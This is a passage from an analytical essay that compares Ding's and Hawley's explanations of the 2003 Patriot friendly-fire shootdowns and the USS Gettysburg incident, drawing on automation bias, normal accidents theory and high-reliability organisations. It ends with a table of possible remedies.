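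The *Gettysburg*'s IFF system had malfunctioned, and the operators who had just come on shift did not know this. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly. The Navy's investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

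The Tornado was also a friendly aircraft returning to base, with a failed identification link that nobody had noticed. But Patriot had labelled the Tornado a missile, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s operators saw unknown contacts. They do not seem to have been following a false label, so automation bias is a less obvious explanation for their error. Both the *Gettysburg* and the *Vincennes* had a captain in command and a team around him, but this did not prevent either shootdown.

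The Navy's findings support Hawley's team on the importance of preparing crews. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed the cruiser's lack of training with the rest of the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup" among its crew. Backup here means that crew members speak up when they think a superior is making a mistake, and a larger crew is safer only if its members do this.

### Ding's explanation of the Patriot shootdowns

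Ding argues that the way the Army bought and developed software led to the Patriot accidents. He blames the "waterfall" method, in which soldiers test a product only when it is nearly finished, and thinks it causes accidents in three ways. Displays are hard to use, developers miss faults that a user would have found, and known faults go unrepaired because it is too late or too expensive to redesign the system.

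Ding's clearest Patriot example is from 1991, when a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. He writes that the Army could not have prevented this failure by improving its culture and structure. That may be too strong, because a clear instruction to restart the computer regularly might have prevented it.

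He makes a weaker claim about 2003, saying that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left too little time and information to override the computer. He cites the British inquiry for this, but the inquiry also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, and it listed training among the contributory factors.

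Ding's evidence on development starts before Patriot entered service, with a congressional auditor's 1983 report that the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had found major problems. Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software in 1985 and, according to Ding, followed the waterfall method. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly.

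Pilots also knew about the danger, because Patriot radars often locked on to their aircraft. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. Ding counts this as a third Patriot friendly-fire incident, although Patriot was the target. Training crews better in when to doubt a missile label would not have protected that battery.

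Much of Ding's remaining evidence comes from Hawley, whom he interviewed in 2022. Hawley told him that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Because Ding relies on Hawley, their agreement about development is not independent confirmation.

Ding also treats the IFF trouble as a failure of Raytheon's technology, but the RAF board traced the Tornado's IFF failure to the aircraft. Closer contact between Patriot crews and Raytheon would not have fixed the aircraft's transponder. Of the eight contributory factors the board listed, only the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles clearly concern Patriot's software. The others include the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation and the aircraft's route.

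He is more convincing about those criteria, which the board thought should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. If users had been able to send such information to the developers and get a quick change, the Tornado might never have appeared as a missile.

Ding offers Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that writes its own software, as an example of a better method. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the unit's flight-planning tool struggled with the number of flights, and its engineers, with help from users, made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. The example is also little evidence of how quickly anyone could safely change a weapon, since a hurried repair to Patriot's classification software could itself cause a shootdown.

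### Where Ding and Hawley disagree

Hawley also blames the waterfall method, and in 2017 he called changing how the military develops systems an even more daunting challenge than the technical one. He and Ding disagree mainly about how much the crew can contribute. Ding calls reliance on adaptable operators an "end-of-pipe solution", which deals with a danger after the developers have created it. Hawley thinks technology "may be the easiest of all to address" and that the human problems are often the hardest.

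Ding's argument favours spending a limited budget on involving soldiers early in design, while Hawley would also want longer training and postings. Hawley's account better explains why crews were using automatic mode at all. The contractor supplied the mode, but the Army chose to rely on it after 1991. Ding could reply that closer contact would have shown developers how soldiers were using the system, as it might have before Dhahran. Even so, the developers could not have made the Army return to its original advice.

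### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Hawley and Ding also disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1984 Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that a small failure spreads before anyone can correct it. A fast-moving failure requires central control, while an unexpected one requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both demands.

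If he was right, better crews and software could make friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot rarer but not eliminate them, and a new safeguard might create a new way to fail. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown fits this last point well, because commanders had put launchers on standby as a precaution and the order to end standby caused the launch. Slowing the system down or simplifying it would then be more promising than adding another check.

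Ding thinks the theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. He cites the physicist Theodore Postol's suggestion that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks, an interaction Ding considers relatively hard to predict. But false tracks themselves were not new, since Riggs had watched soldiers in Kuwait follow one before the invasion. The Tornado shootdown was even less surprising, because Army tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

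Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. These organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People there defer to whoever knows most about a problem, learn from small failures and stay wary when everything seems to be going well. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

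On this theory, a Patriot unit with experienced and wary soldiers should shoot down fewer friendly aircraft than one with the same equipment but without such soldiers. Alpha Battery chose to examine the flight data while Echo Battery fired, which is some evidence for the theory, though Alpha had more time. Patriot crews would also find it harder than carrier crews to become highly reliable, because carrier crews, like air traffic controllers, get constant practice at the real job.

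Even carriers may find it difficult to avoid accidents during a war. Task & Purpose reported that the *Harry S. Truman*, the carrier the *Gettysburg* was accompanying, lost two more aircraft in accidents on board during the same deployment. Ding points out that many of the military operations in this research took place outside combat, where safety competed less with other aims.

Navy officials called all four incidents they investigated from the USS Truman's deployment preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Perrow could still be right that a system of that kind was bound to have an accident eventually, even if each one was preventable. But his theory does not predict when. Two shootdowns in a short war are too few to show whether Patriot had reached the limit of what good organisation could achieve,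 particularly as Patriot units were not especially well organised for the purpose.

### What would have saved the two aircraft

For the F/A-18, the answer depends partly on whether an operator approved the launch. Hawley and Riggs both describe an automatic launch. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which says an operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Lewis was well placed to know, having briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance within a year of the shootdown. His version is better evidence of automation bias than Hawley's own, because in it the launch required an operator's approval.

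| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF | Yes, according to the RAF board | Only if the track was the jet itself and Patriot queried it |
| Better software | Probably, with narrower missile criteria | Possibly, but the repair depends on where the false track came from |
| Approval for every shot | No, if the crew was already in semi-automatic mode | Probably on Hawley's account, no on Lewis's |
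| More expert crew | Possibly, by waiting | Possibly, by checking the track's speed or knowing what the order would do |
| Better link to other units | Probably | Not if they only repeated the same error |

The first answer for the Tornado is the firmest in the table. The RAF board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Patriot also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form, but loading them might not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

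Changing the firing mode may not prevent similar shootdowns. According to Brookings, a later Army manual lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, but crews still typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and was reporting a ballistic missile when it shot down the F/A-18, so crews could have left the system in automatic mode both times under the later rule.

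Crews with more expertise could have helped in both cases, but only if they had time to use it. The crew at Echo Battery had only seconds left, so expertise would have been more useful earlier, when someone could still have asked why the battalion kept seeing false missiles.

These remedies can be combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew stops 10% of mistaken engagements. Training that raised this to 55% would cut the share that go ahead from 90% to 45%, halving the number of shootdowns. Halving the number of friendly aircraft with a silent transponder would also halve shootdowns, as would halving the share of those aircraft that the software labels as missiles. If the three improvements work independently, making all of them would leave one-eighth of the original shootdowns. Hawley's training could therefore be worth paying for even if Ding is right that the trouble began with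 the software.
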